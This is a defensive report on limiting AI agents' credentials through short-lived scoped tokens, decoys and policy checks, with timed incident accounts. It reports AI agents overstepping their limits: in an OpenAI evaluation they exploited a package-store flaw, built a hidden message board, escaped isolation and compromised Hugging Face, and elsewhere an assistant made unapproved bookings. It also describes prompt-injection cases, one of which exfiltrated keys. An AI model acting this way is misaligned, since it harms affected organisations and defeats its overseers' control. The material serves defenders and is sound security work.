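# Just-in-time credentials, honeytokens and inline policy enforcement for AI agents with broad access

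## Why AI agents hold broad access and where the three defences act

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions such as database queries, file edits or payments. The model receives a task, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call, repeating these steps until the task ends. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of recent emails about an event. The model searches the mailbox, retrieves the messages and writes the summary to a file.

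Each of those calls reaches a service that must verify the caller using a credential, which is a secret or signed token that the service accepts as proof of who is calling and what they may do. Agents often hold credentials that permit far more than the task requires, which increases the damage possible if an agent misbehaves or someone steals its credentials.

Three defences address this problem. A just-in-time credential is created when a task needs it, covers only that task and expires soon afterwards. A honeytoken, also called a canary token, is a decoy credential, record, file or tool with no legitimate use, so any use of it raises an alert. (A honeypot is a whole decoy system or service.) Inline policy enforcement checks each proposed action against written rules before it takes effect, and blocks it if the rules do not allow it.

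### How an agent proves who it is

The simplest credential is an API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who holds the string can use it. Under OAuth, a standard for delegating access, a user authorises a program, which then receives a token that carries some of the user's rights. A program can also have a workload identity, which belongs to the running program and not to a person. Microsoft's cloud calls one form of this a service principal. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, lists standards that might serve for agents, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to workloads. The Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to find and call outside tools, relies on OAuth.

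In practice, many organisations use several kinds of identity for their agents at once. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 52% said their organisations use workload identities for agents, 43% named shared service accounts and 31% said agents run under a human user's identity. Only 36% give an agent its own identity, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

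Which method an agent uses depends a good deal on where it runs. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* sorts the agents in its customers' environments into three types. Chatbots with access to company systems mostly connect through static keys or tokens that their creator pasted in. Local agents, such as coding assistants on an employee's laptop, have no identity of their own and act with the employee's credentials, so the systems they reach cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. Production agents run as background services in the cloud, and someone has to deliberately create accounts for them.

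### Why the access exceeds the task

Saltzer and Schroeder formulated the principle of least privilege in 1975, which says that a program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires. Badman and Kosinski (2026) point out in *What is just-in-time access?* that the principle has two dimensions. One is scope, the set of actions and resources a credential permits, and the other is time. Standing access is permission that stays valid whether or not any task currently needs it, and credential lifetime is the time from a credential's issue to its expiry.

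Agents make both dimensions hard to get right, mainly because nobody knows the tasks in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent's task is known only from its user's request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs access to that one page and the right to write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read and no longer needs to write. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one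 after that may concern another repository.

A developer who must set an agent's permissions once, at set-up, therefore has to grant everything that any later task might need. Permissions that a given task doesn't use are excess during that task, and a more versatile agent has more of them. This is why *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that agents' flexibility, which makes them useful, also tempts developers to expose broad tools and credentials from the start.

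*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by job role only because no one could reissue a person's rights for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so the paper argues that software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The software can get them wrong, however, because a task description can be ambiguous, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for more than the user intended. Booth and colleagues still list as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict.

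Convenience is a second cause. Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that writing a key into the configuration is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, and that the person setting up the agent is often a business user who has never heard of OAuth. Token Security describes a sales manager who builds a chatbot on an administrator's key to the customer system and shares the chatbot with the whole sales department, so that everyone in the department can act through that key. Organisations also grant too much access to keep automated processes from failing, as Badman and Kosinski note.

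The third cause is inheritance. An agent that works under its user's identity can do whatever the user can do, including things the user does rarely and carefully. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, recommend that an agent never reach a record its user could not open, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. That limit is sensible, but it still allows much more than least privilege would, because most users hold far more rights than any one request requires.

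Agents don't reliably avoid using access they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with excessive privileges in more than 30% of cases, although a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough.

### How common standing access is

The most direct figures come from a survey by the password-management company 1Password, run between 26 May and 3 June 2026, of 1,000 full-time staff at US firms with at least 250 employees. Half worked in IT and security and half in software development. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that 40% of the developers grant agents persistent access, which nobody withdraws when the task ends, and 24% write credentials directly into code, scripts or configuration files. The most common credential problem,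 reported by 38% of all respondents, was outages and delays from expired or revoked credentials and similar faults, which suggests that the fear of breakage is well founded.

Token Security examined configurations rather than surveying people. It found that chatbots with access to company systems use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth for 51% of their actions on outside services. Of these chatbots, 65.4% have never been used, but their access is still live.

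1Password sells access control for agents, and Token Security sells a platform that discovers agents and enforces policies on them, so both gain if buyers find the numbers alarming. The 40% is fairly reliable because developers were describing their own habits. Atwell's figure that agents reach unapproved data at 41% of organisations is less reliable, because 71% of the same respondents admit to gaps in seeing which agents use credentials, and Atwell concedes that anyone's account of what agents touch is a best guess. Token Security's percentages come from inspection, but only of its own customers. None of these figures gives a rate for companies in general, though it would be surprising if the practice were rare. Excess permissions also predate agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities of all kinds used 1% of their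 permissions.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), however, recommends against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. The Australian Signals Directorate issued the guidance jointly with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

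### Three ways in which the access does harm

An outsider can hijack an organisation's agent by hiding instructions in content the agent reads and then follows, an attack called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions phishing emails that cause a mail-reading agent to download malware. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on the coding agent Claude Code in which text hidden in a code file led the agent to read API keys from a settings file and send them out through the network command "ping". The product allowed that command without human approval. In the 1Password survey, 47% of developers agreed that one of their agents had taken an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content.

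An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker, while pursuing the task it was given. In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) adds that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not reverse it.

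In the remaining case, an attacker steals a credential and gives it to their own agent to use. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that malicious actors already use AI models to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools. Stolen credentials are common. According to 1Password, Verizon's 2026 data breach report found credential abuse in 39% of breaches, more than any other action it tracks.

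The cases differ in two ways that matter for defence. Hijacked and overreaching agents run on the organisation's own systems, where it can inspect every call, whereas an attacker's agent runs on a machine the organisation never sees. Attackers also commonly search for secrets, while an overreaching agent usually uses the access it already has.

### One misuse in four steps

In an invented example that later sections reuse, a retailer runs a customer-support agent that reads tickets and customer records, issues refunds and sends email. It starts automatically on each new ticket, and no one watches it work. Its configuration file holds three long-lived keys that let it read every customer record, refund any order and email any address. The developer also gave it a command line for opening attachments. Its standing instructions set a $100 refund limit, but they are only text in the prompt, and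 an attacker may persuade the model to ignore them. A typical ticket requires access to one record, perhaps one refund, and one reply to the sender.

Now a ticket arrives about a late parcel, with hidden text telling the agent to export the customer list. The agent opens the configuration file, finds the database key and uses it to log in. It explores the database, listing tables and sampling records until it finds names and addresses. Then it emails them all to an outside address.

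| Step | Just-in-time credential | Honeytoken | Inline policy enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a credential | The file holds no lasting key | A decoy key lies in the file | A rule can bar the agent from opening the file |
| Use it | The database refuses an expired key | Use of the decoy key raises an alert | A rule can bar direct connections to the database |
| Explore | Scope confines the key to one customer | Reading a decoy record raises an alert | A rule can limit how many records the agent reads |
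| Act | Only actions within scope succeed | No effect unless the action touches a decoy | A rule can block mail to unknown addresses |

Just-in-time credentials help most against the outside attacker, because a stolen key may well have expired before it can be used. They do little to stop the overreaching agent. If the ticket calls for a refund, the agent properly receives a credential for refunds, and it can use even a short-lived credential to issue a refund that the customer should not get. A hijacked agent can do the same until the credential expires. The retailer can reduce this risk with a credential broker, a service outside the agent that obtains or holds credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. The agent then has no key to leak, though it can still ask the broker for the wrong action.

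Honeytokens also miss the overreaching agent, but for a different reason. It has a working key and a task to do, so it will probably never touch a decoy. Honeytokens fit the two cases in which someone is searching, though an intruder who goes straight to a known target may not touch any decoy either.

Inline policy enforcement is the main protection against overreach because it is the only one of the three defences that checks the action itself. An enforcement point intercepts the action, a decision point evaluates the rules and returns allow or deny, and the enforcement point carries out the decision. If the enforcement point sits between the agent and its tools, an attacker can bypass it by using a stolen database key from elsewhere. Moving the check in front of the database closes that gap, but no placement makes up for a missing rule. Apelblat describes a support pipeline in which a ticket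 asks for a password reset on someone else's administrator account. The agents comply because each is technically permitted to do its part and no check confirms that the account belongs to the sender.

Refusing a key or blocking an email stops the harm immediately. After an alert, a person or an automated system must still revoke the agent's access, which means making the credential or client unusable before the credential would have expired. Time to harm runs from the agent's first misuse of access to the first damage that cannot be undone. Time to contain starts at the same moment and runs until the first request refused because of the misuse. The alert prevents the damage only if time to contain is shorter than time to harm. For example, if the support agent tries the decoy key within five seconds and sends the customer list after ninety seconds, a security team that revokes its access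 in ten minutes is too late to protect the list.

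## Estimating how quickly an agent can do harm with the access it finds

The ninety seconds in the support-agent example is invented. Defenders need their own estimate before they choose a credential lifetime or promise a response time. To make one, they list what each credential can reach, find the shortest path from there to irreversible damage, and compare the result with intrusions that investigators have timed.

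### What each credential reaches

The support agent's list has three keys, one each for the customer database, refunds and email. But a credential can lead to others. If the customer database contains a password for the warehouse system, an agent with the database key can get into the warehouse system too. The defender therefore has to follow each credential until it leads to nothing new.

Role names can hide much of this reach. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-3168 attacked one organisation's Azure cloud using two compromised service principals. One held roles including Storage Account Contributor, Contributor and SQL DB Contributor, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*. Those roles let the attackers delete storage accounts and retrieve their access keys. Each key is a new credential that keeps working after the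 defender disables the service principal, until someone replaces the key.

Credentials that the agent finds for itself belong on the list too. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test of how well an agent finds them, run by GitGuardian, a company that sells software for detecting leaked secrets. Its researchers planted nine credentials in the configuration files, old revisions and side branches of a simulated repository on GitHub, a service where developers store and share code. They then had an attack agent search the repository without a dedicated secrets scanner.

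In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general review of the repository's security. One of the keys it found remained only in the repository's history, because the next revision had removed it. The model declined to use any of the credentials, so the test measures only discovery. The result excludes runs in which the agent did not investigate, so it is not a success rate for all runs.

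Any secret in a repository, file or message that the agent can read therefore belongs on the defender's list of the agent's access, even if a developer has since deleted it, because deleting a secret from a file doesn't stop it from working. GitHub's documentation tells owners to replace an exposed credential immediately, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos en cinco* (2026) notes, and treats cleaning up the history as secondary.

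### The shortest path to lasting damage

The defender can draw the finished list as a map. Each point is something an attacker may hold, such as a key or an open login, and each line is an action that leads from one point to the next and takes a certain time. Time to harm is the smallest total among all the paths that end in irreversible damage:

time to harm = minimum over all paths of (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

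Here t₁ to tₙ are the durations of the steps on one path. Suppose the support agent takes 5 seconds to open its configuration file, 5 to log in to the database, 50 to explore it and 30 to email the customer list. That path takes 90 seconds. The same file also holds the payment key. If using the key to issue a false refund takes another 10 seconds, the shortest path takes 15 seconds.

The retailer may well decide it can absorb one false refund. It could then count harm only from the hundredth false refund, or from the first leak of more than a few customer records, which would make the estimated time to harm longer. It should choose this threshold before it times anything, because otherwise it will be tempted to define harm as whatever its security team can prevent.

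Whether damage can be undone depends on the set-up as well as the action. Nobody can recall data that has reached an attacker, but a deleted storage account may be recoverable from a backup, unless the attacker can delete the backup too. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure en quelques* reports that Storm-3168 also attacked several of its victim's backup and recovery mechanisms. If one credential gives access to both the data and the backup, the defender should treat deletion as permanent.

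The map shows only the paths somebody knows about. A software flaw can add a path between two points that looked unconnected, and in the summer of 2026 agents at OpenAI found several such flaws.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against dangerous cyber activity to run ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, an internal package store. Many of them used the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces much of what followed to Artifactory.

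In May, agents in training runs used the shared credential to leave each other notes in Artifactory, which grew into an improvised message board without any exploit. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens and used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. Any access map drawn beforehand would have shown the credential reaching little besides software packages.

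A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. It continued until the traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, eight days after the alert, responders found the administrator-level compromise, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

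OpenAI rebuilt the store, revoked the old shared credential, removed it from new runs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents found other paths and were on the public internet again early on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online. On 9 July they also got the store to issue access tokens valid for a year.

Meanwhile the agents looked for answers to their test tasks on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. It checked that they gave write access and posted them to the message board for agents in later runs to use. Sharing credentials this way shortens every later path, because only the first agent spends time finding them.

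About 19 hours after that discovery, the board also held credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which an agent had obtained through a flaw in how those systems processed datasets. Agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). By 13 July they had copied private data and four private code repositories, which revoking credentials later could not undo.

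Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's next relevant alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets store. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Stopping them within two hours of the alert would have protected those secrets. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face only on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere.

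Stopping the run in June and replacing the credential would probably not have been enough to prevent the July compromise, because the agents came back through a different flaw within two days of a rebuild. But stopping the run would have ended its access to Artifactory a week earlier and perhaps prompted a closer look at the message board, whose significance OpenAI's incident leaders did not recognise even in early July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

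Section IX of OpenAI's report lists the changes the company then promised. OpenAI is restricting outbound connections to approved destinations, running risky code in isolated virtual machines and adding more monitoring, including decoy tripwires. It is building a tool to halt evaluations by type. It is also extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. If the people paged about a severe alert cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

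None of these changes shortens the life of a credential, and OpenAI could not have shortened the life of the 14 user tokens because they belonged to another company's users. The new timetable addresses the failure of 19 July, since pausing within an hour of the alert would have protected the 956 secrets. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI made that judgement itself, in hindsight, and it assumes that the people paged would have stopped the run, which the on-call staff in June did not do.

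### Five minutes from a search to a vault

An hour would have been much too slow in a case that Microsoft published on 5 November 2026. An AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found an application's leaked secret and used it to sign in to the victim's cloud as a service principal. Five minutes after the search began, the agent started taking data from Azure Key Vault, which stores programs' keys and passwords. A batch of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, but corrected requests succeeded about 28 seconds later.

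Help Net Security reports that no human helped with the correction. Infobae more cautiously describes a sequence compatible with adaptive problem-solving, which Microsoft offers as an indication of how agents behave. Either way, a defender can't rely on errors to slow an attacker for long.

The victim had less than five minutes, however. Time to harm starts at the sign-in, and the agent had already spent part of the five minutes searching GitHub, where the victim could not see it.

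Press accounts disagree about which software the attacker used. Help Net Security ties the case to a campaign built on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributes the case to agentic software in general, not to ARTEX by name. Infobae refers to "tools such as ARTEX", and Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* quotes a similar phrase from Microsoft, "agentic tooling like ARTEX". The broader attribution to agentic software therefore seems more likely to be right.

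ARTEX is an attack framework in which an operator states a goal in plain language, a planning agent divides it into short tasks, and worker agents carry them out with common tools and report back. Its developer published it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October, but copies still circulate, and GitGuardian has counted roughly 45 such frameworks, including variants. A defender should therefore assume that any attacker can work as fast as these frameworks allow.

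### One supplier's credentials, many customers

ConnectWise supplies software to firms that manage other companies' IT. Its Cloud Backup product used applications that already had permission to enter customers' Microsoft 365 environments (tenants). In October 2026, Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, used stolen credentials for these applications to attempt sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. No person had to log in, so no one could receive a prompt and refuse it. At one point the group made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes with four credentials.

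Some reports blur the difference between attempted and successful compromises. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes the theft as enabling access to more than 2,250 tenants. The security firm Huntress looked for traces of the attackers' network address and found sign-in activity in almost 1,000 tenants and successful sign-ins in more than 300.

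Some of Storm-0940's intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* explains that Microsoft saw no successful sign-in from one password-guessing run with more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, so the three-hour figure must come from other intrusions in the wider campaign. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework to their* (2026) wrongly attaches the figure to that run.

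The FBI gave the same figure in an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX để* indicates that the FBI took it from Microsoft's data, so both figures probably come from the same set of observations.

Attackers can also gain privileged access without yet doing damage, and these attackers used it partly to stay in. In one tenant, Huntress saw an application add itself to the top administrator role. The attackers also planted new secrets set to expire in 2028. Revoking only the stolen ConnectWise credential would have made its next request fail but left the planted secrets working.

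It isn't clear how much of the speed came from AI. Microsoft reports that ARTEX accelerated the campaign's reconnaissance and its abuse of applications. However, Huntress noted that the sign-ins went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and thought this suggested a script working from a list. An ordinary script can sign in quickly, and a language model is more useful when the next step depends on the result of the last.

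### Seven minutes of deletion

In Storm-3168's attack on Azure, one service principal carried out more than 300 successful discovery operations over about 15.5 hours. The other listed the virtual machines and resource groups of two subscriptions in five seconds, according to Clubic. It then requested the keys of a nonexistent storage account and, when that failed, immediately began deleting things. Within 35 minutes it attempted more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations.

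The heaviest destruction took about seven minutes, during which the attackers tried to delete storage accounts more than 100 times, or roughly once every four seconds. Most of the targeted accounts were lost. The time to harm was shorter than seven minutes, because the first permanent loss came as soon as a deletion succeeded on an account without a backup. A team that cut off access after three minutes would still have saved some of the accounts. If the discovery came before the deletions, as Clubic's report suggests, a team that noticed it early would have had many hours to respond.

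Resource locks and deletion protection on storage blocked some of the operations without anyone having to notice the attack. A resource lock is an Azure setting that prevents deletion until someone removes the lock. It takes a line off the defender's map, provided the stolen credential can't also remove it. The victim's databases survived because the attackers' deletion requests used an unsupported version of the interface. That is less reassuring, because the agent in the Key Vault case corrected much the same kind of mistake in 28 seconds.

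The evidence that this was an AI attack is fairly good but indirect. *AI and agents*, Microsoft's listing of its security posts, labels the attack "agentic-driven". Microsoft inferred automated execution from the timing, the overlapping use of tokens and the division of tasks, all of which could also fit a conventional script. The stronger evidence comes from the security company Sysdig, which had investigated the same group earlier and found attack code containing natural-language reasoning. How the attackers got in is unknown. The secret for one of the two service principals had appeared in a public GitHub issue and remained in its edit history, but Microsoft could not confirm that the attackers used it.

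### Comparing the observed times

Black Engineer also describes a slower intrusion, linked to the security company Barracuda, in which an attacker started from an unused cloud key and compromised about ten cloud accounts before anyone detected it. The table lists that case with the others and shows what the agents or attackers did, except in the last two rows, which show OpenAI's response times.

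| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian's test | Run begins | Agent starts searching for secrets | 6–13 seconds | Help Net Security |
| Key Vault, correction | Requests fail | Corrected requests succeed | About 28 seconds | Help Net Security |
| Key Vault, whole case | Agent starts searching GitHub | Agent starts taking data | 5 minutes | Help Net Security |
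| ConnectWise sign-ins | First of more than 200 sign-ins | Last of them | Under 4 minutes | Tom's Hardware |
| Storm-0940, some intrusions | Initial targeting | Privileged access | Under 3 hours | Tom's Hardware |
| Storm-3168, discovery | First discovery operation | Last discovery operation | About 15.5 hours | Biometric Update |
| Storm-3168, destruction | Main deletion sequence begins | Sequence ends | About 7 minutes | Biometric Update |
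| Hugging Face, user tokens | Agent finds 14 tokens | Agents share production credentials | About 19 hours | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face, servers | First code runs on one server | Administrator-level access to several clusters | Under 13 hours | OpenAI |
| Barracuda case | Attacker starts from an unused key | Detection | 44 hours | Black Engineer |
| OpenAI, June alert | Alert on 27 June | Credentials revoked on 5 July | 8 days | OpenAI |
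| OpenAI, July alert | Alert on 19 July | Responders begin stopping runs | About 5.5 hours | OpenAI |

Averaging these times would be meaningless because they measure different intervals. Only the whole Key Vault case runs from an attacker's first move to the first loss of data, and even that clock starts before the victim's. The three-hour clock stops before any damage occurs, and the Storm-3168 destruction clock starts at about the time damage begins.

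The reported times are also short partly because the fastest cases are the ones that get publicized. Infobae stresses that the five minutes describes one observed case, not the typical incident. *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks in Under*, from IBTimes Australia, reports that the FBI's three hours was also a fastest case. The fastest of many intrusions can be much faster than the average. If 100 intrusions take eight hours on average and their durations follow an exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, the expected time of the fastest is eight hours divided by 100, or just under five minutes. A five-minute case is therefore compatible with an eight-hour average. Published cases also leave out failed attacks, and most of Storm-0940's targeting attempts failed.

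Defenders still have good reason to plan for the fast cases, because a response that takes as long as the average intrusion will be too late for many intrusions. No public data shows the full spread of attack times, so nobody can yet say what share of attacks a ten-minute response would stop.

The observed times are more useful for checking single steps on the map. If the retailer has allowed an hour for an intruder to explore its cloud account, it should reconsider, because Storm-3168's second service principal listed two subscriptions in five seconds. If it has assumed that a failed request will delay an attacker until the next day, 28 seconds is a better estimate. One of the retailer's own agents may be even faster if it overreaches, because it already has a working credential.

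Speed makes attackers easier to notice. ARTEX doesn't hide its activity by default, and its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in logs, Help Net Security reports. Microsoft also advises defenders to deploy decoys, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre agrees that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed, but warns that later ones may be built for stealth. A quieter agent would take longer to do harm, but the defender might not receive an alert until the data was gone.

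## Issuing credentials that are short-lived and narrow

A defender can remove paths from the access map before any attack begins. If the support agent's database credential opens only one customer's record and expires after 15 minutes, a thief can't use it to reach the full customer list and has little time to use it at all. The retailer needs a service that issues such credentials on request, and it has to decide what a program must prove to get one.

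### How a program obtains a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program of any kind can give an issuer one token and receive another that suits its next call. *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, by Lynch and Panchal, applies the idea to agents. Their design uses Vault, HashiCorp's product for storing and issuing secrets, and Microsoft's variant of the exchange. In their example, a user asks an agent for a list of products, and the agent gets it from a database through a separate tool server.

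The agent program starts by proving its own identity. Lynch and Panchal's agent sends an ID and a client secret, in effect a password for a program. That secret is still a long-lived key, and anyone who copies it can pose as the agent. A workload identity can avoid this problem. The platform that started the program vouches for it with a short-lived certificate or signed statement, so nobody has to store a password in the program's configuration. Jones and colleagues let an issuer skip this proof of identity, but they warn that anyone with a stolen token could then trade it for others.

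The program also presents the user's authority as a signed subject token that identifies the user. In the HashiCorp design, the user logs in to a web page through Microsoft's identity service, which issues a token with the user's name and groups. The web page then passes the token to the agent. Under the standard, the program can add an actor token to identify itself, and the issuer can then produce a token that names both parties. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. They use the term impersonation when the new token names only the user, as it does without an actor token, and the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from the person.

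The request can also specify a scope and an audience, which is the service where the program will use the token. Both fields are optional in the standard, so a cautious issuer should reject requests that omit them. It should also scrutinize requests that name several services, because the resulting token carries every requested scope at every requested service. A token for reading and refunding at three services grants six combinations of scope and service, even if the task needs only two.

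If the issuer approves, it returns the new token and its lifetime in seconds. In the standard's examples, one token lasts 60 seconds and another lasts an hour. The program attaches the token to its call. The service verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the token names this service as its audience, has not expired and covers the requested action. The service refuses the token after it expires, so nobody has to remember to revoke it.

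### A token for one support ticket

The retailer's agent starts automatically when a ticket arrives, so no employee is logged in to supply a subject token. Suppose that customers must log in before they write to support. The ticket system can then sign a short-lived token that identifies the customer who opened the ticket, and the agent program can exchange it for this one:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
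|---|---|---|
| iss | retailer-token-service | The issuer |
| sub | customer-4821 | The person for whom the agent acts |
| act | support-agent | The program that acts |
| aud | customer-records | The only service that should accept the token |
| scope | record:4821:read | Read one customer's record, change nothing |
| iat | 08:00:00 | Time of issue |
| exp | 08:15:00 | Time of expiry |

The customer number has to come from the ticket system. If the issuer accepted any number the agent asked for, instructions hidden in the ticket could lead the agent to request every customer's record in turn. The issuer should compare the customer in the requested scope with the one in the subject token and refuse the request if they differ.

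With this token, the attack from the parcel ticket mostly fails. The agent can still obey the hidden text, but it can read only the record of the customer who sent the ticket. The danger is greater if an honest customer forwards a document that someone else has tampered with, because the agent could then email that customer's record to an outsider. To issue a refund or send the reply, the agent program needs separate tokens for the payment and email services, each with a narrow scope.

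The scope in the table works only if the record service enforces it. Jones and colleagues leave the meaning of scope strings to each service, and a service that supports only "read" and "write" can't limit the agent to customer 4821. The retailer would have to add a database rule that filters rows by customer, or put a small filtering service in front of the database.

The issuer may also return more than the program requested. In Lynch and Panchal's worked example, the agent asks for permission to read products and receives a token, valid for about 85 minutes, that also permits listing, writing and deleting them. This is sample output in a tutorial, but a developer who copies the design could easily get similar tokens, so the retailer should inspect the tokens it receives.

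When an agent delegates part of a job to another agent, the standard allows the act field to hold a chain of actors, with the current one on the outside and earlier ones nested inside. Services may use only the current actor to decide on access, and the earlier ones are included for information. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards don't define one consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose rules for preserving and checking the chain. Both documents are drafts, so two suppliers' products may well interpret the same chain differently.

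### Database accounts that exist for one job

Many databases require a username and password and can't accept an OAuth token. Vault handles this with dynamic secrets, which are credentials it creates on request and deletes when they expire.

In the HashiCorp design, the agent passes its exchanged token to the tool server, which uses it to log in to Vault. Vault checks that this agent obtained the token and that the token is meant for this tool server. It then looks up the user's groups to find which database role applies, creates a new account with that role and gives the username and password to the tool server. The tool server runs the query and returns the results to the agent, which never sees the password. Vault deletes the account when it expires.

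A thief who copies the password therefore gets an account that will soon be deleted. Each request also has its own account, so investigators can trace a query in the database's log back to the user who prompted it. Lynch and Panchal also describe a simpler option in which Vault keeps one account and periodically changes its password. Several sessions may then share that account, which makes it harder to tell whose query caused any damage.

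In this arrangement, Vault needs permission to create database accounts, so an attacker who takes over Vault can create them too.

Dynamic accounts are short-lived by design, but they aren't necessarily narrow. Lynch and Panchal show the logs of a request from a user called Bob to list all products. Vault created an account with the role "readwrite" because that role was attached to Bob's groups. The account therefore had Bob's general permissions, although his request only needed read access. To narrow the support agent's credentials to the task, the retailer would have to define a role for each kind of task and let the ticket determine which one applies.

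### Tokens that a thief cannot replay

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes how to tie a token to a cryptographic key so that a copy of the token is useless without the key.

The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a signature that proves it has the private key, and the issuer binds the token to that public key. For every later call, the program signs a new proof that covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service accepts the call only if the signature matches the key bound to the token. A thief who copies both the token and a proof gains little, because the proof works only for one address and for a short time,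 and the service can reject an identifier it has already seen.

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues bind the token to a certificate instead in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*. In mutual TLS, the program and the service each show a certificate when they open an encrypted connection, and the service checks that the program's certificate matches the token. This probably suits agents that run as cloud services, since their platform may already give them certificates. DPoP is easier to add to programs on a laptop or in a browser.

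Either method stops an outside attacker who has copied a token from a log, a message or a form, unless the attacker also gets the private key. The support agent has a command line, so if the key is in a file it can read, an attacker can use hidden instructions to tell it to send both the token and the key. The key therefore belongs in storage that signs on request but never releases the key.

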